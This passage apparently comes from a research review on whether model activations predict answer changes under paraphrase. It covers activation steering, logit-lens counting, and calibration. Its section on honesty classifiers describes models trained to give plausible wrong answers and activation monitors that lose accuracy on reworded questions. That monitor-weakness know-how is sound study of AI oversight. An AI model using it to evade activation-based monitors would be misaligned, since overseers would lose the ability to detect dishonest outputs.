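Accuracy losses do not reveal why one rewrite changes an answer and another leaves it alone. Hu and colleagues looked for the reason in the activations. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of their 500 original questions correctly, and 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions (8.1%) made it answer wrongly. They recorded the last prompt token's representation at layers 52 and 54 of the model's 64 layers and predicted these failures from three numbers:

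- the margin on the original question;
- the distance between the original's and the rewrite's representations at layer 52;
- the gain, which is that distance at layer 54 divided by the distance at layer 52.

The researchers measured the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing rewrite gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The margin alone reached 0.869, and all three numbers together reached 0.953. The result barely changed when the researchers kept only rewrites that had passed the audit.

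Size is therefore somewhat informative, but the prediction was less reliable on new material. On rewrites of questions from another collection, ReClor, the same formula scored 0.926, while the margin alone scored 0.956. Only 15 of those rewrites failed, so the comparison is uncertain.

To test whether the direction of the change matters, the researchers took 72 failing rewrites and moved each one's layer-54 representation halfway back to that of the original question. This corrected 51.4% of the answers, while movements of the same length in random directions corrected 2.8%. The comparison does not fully separate the effect of direction from that of size, because moving straight back also reduces the distance to the original more than any other movement of that length.

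A second experiment removed this advantage. The change at layer 54 can be split into two parts:

change at layer 54 = (1 + q) × change at layer 52 + r

Here q is a number and r is perpendicular to the change at layer 52. Suppose the change is (1, 0) at layer 52 and either (1, 2) or (1, −2) at layer 54. Both later changes have length 2.24, so the distance and the gain are the same. But if the margin was 1 and the readout adds the second entry to it, the margin becomes 3 for (1, 2) and −1 for (1, −2). The earlier example of two readouts shows the same effect.

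For 44 questions with both failing and harmless rewrites, Hu and colleagues swapped the direction of r between the two and kept all the lengths fixed. Using the harmless rewrite's direction corrected 75% of the failures, compared with about 39% for random directions, which may have helped only by replacing a harmful one. The reverse swap gave a clearer result, with the failing rewrite's direction making 34% of the correct answers wrong, compared with about 1% for random directions.

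In a test on ReClor, restoring part of the original activations reduced the distance at layer 54 by about 10% but did not clearly improve the answers on average across all the rewrites.

The harmful direction also depends on the input, so a monitor could not simply look for one fixed "failure direction". When the researchers presented the answer options in four different orders, 32 rewrites failed in at least one order, but 28 of them failed in only one and none failed in all four. The corrections also require the original question's activations, which a monitor does not have when it receives only a reworded prompt.

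### Same number inside, different answer outside

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, studied a simpler task, in which Llama-3.2-3B had to count how often "apple" appeared in a space-separated list of ten apples. Venkatesh phrased the instruction in five ways and applied the model's final readout to the representation before and after layer 26 of 28. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the number the model would favour if it answered at that point.

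| Phrasing | Number before layer 26 | Number after layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Before layer 26, the model favoured the correct number, 10, with both the original and "how many" phrasings, but its final answer to the original was wrong. The favoured number was the same for the tally and list-first phrasings both before and after that layer, but of these two, only the tally phrasing led to the correct answer.

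The favoured number is only a summary of the representation. The full vectors may have differed between phrasings, and the last layers could also draw on other tokens. The experiment is therefore consistent with the rule that identical representations give identical outputs, provided that they contain everything the later layers use. It covers only five phrasings in one model, but it shows that a model may not output the right number even when that number can be read from one of its layers.

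### Classifiers that read honesty from activations

The same problem affects classifiers that try to detect honesty or truth from a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that large language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, so a linear classifier can separate true statements from false ones. Because such a classifier reads the activations separately from the model's own output, rewording can change its result without changing the model's answer, which produces a false alarm. A later layer can also change the answer after the classifier has read the activations, as in the counting task.

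Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two versions of each of five models, an "honest" one on correct answers and a "dishonest" one on plausible wrong answers. Linear classifiers then learned to tell the two versions apart by their activations. Their AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions, barely better than guessing.

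The paraphrase test differed in more than wording. It used a separate set of 106 questions, and its models may have been trained with different settings because the original computing environment was lost. A score on the same 106 questions in their original wording would have separated the effect of paraphrasing from these other differences, but Zolfaghari doesn't report one.

Two other results make it doubtful that wording explains the whole drop. The classifiers still scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on MMLU questions, which cover subjects such as biology and mathematics and differ from the training questions far more than a paraphrase does. Replacing a few words also lowered the scores about as much as translating the question into another language and back, to 0.587 and 0.579 respectively in Llama-3.1-8B, for example.

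The classifiers may have partly detected differences between training runs rather than dishonesty. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari trained two versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a classifier told them apart with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00. The direction that separated these versions overlapped little with the "honesty" direction, but removing it still made the honesty classifier less certain.

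Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that superficial changes to statements made it harder to tell true ones from false ones by the model's activations. This happened across several datasets, models and kinds of classifier, even when the model answered correctly. A classifier meant to detect dishonesty therefore needs testing on reworded versions of the same examples, with the model unchanged.

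### Changing what counts as true

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested the stability of truth judgments without rewording the statements. Instead, they treated some statements that are neither true nor false as if they were true. Some of these came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

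In one test, they retrained linear classifiers with these statements labelled as true. In the other, they put 100 of the statements in the prompt before asking the model about a real fact. In both, they measured the share of true statements that were no longer accepted as true. Across 21 models, the median for the classifiers was below 2% for facts about cities, 4% for medical facts and 8% for word definitions. For the prompted answers about cities, the median was 51% to 53% with invented names and 17% to 27% with fiction.

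The two tests change different things, so the contrast between their results does not show that models have stable internal beliefs but give unstable answers. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary and leaves the activations unchanged, while adding statements to the prompt can change the activations. The low figures come from changing the labels, so they show that the boundary is stable but not whether the activations would stay stable if the prompt changed.

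### Estimating confidence by pushing the activations

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, use stability to estimate whether an answer is correct. They leave the prompt alone and change the final layer's representation h of each answer token:

new representation = h + ε × d

The unit vector d points in the direction that lowers the chosen token's probability fastest. The distance ε rises in five steps from 4 to 20. A small classifier then predicts whether the answer is correct, using measurements such as how far h must move before another token becomes the most likely.

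The researchers judged the method partly by its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are correct, the gap is 20 points. Across four models and three test sets, the method's error was about 55% lower than that of the best earlier method. For Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice questions, the error was 6.3%, compared with 12.1% and 45.6% for two earlier methods. The AUC for separating correct answers from wrong ones was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for both earlier methods. But on open-ended questions, one of the earlier methods separated correct answers from wrong ones slightly better.

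The classifier also used the model's original uncertainty, which was among its most informative inputs, so the gains do not come from stability alone. The method tests only the direction that most directly makes the chosen token less likely. Rewording may move the representation in another direction or change it in earlier layers, so a high confidence score does not mean the answer would stay the same under a paraphrase.
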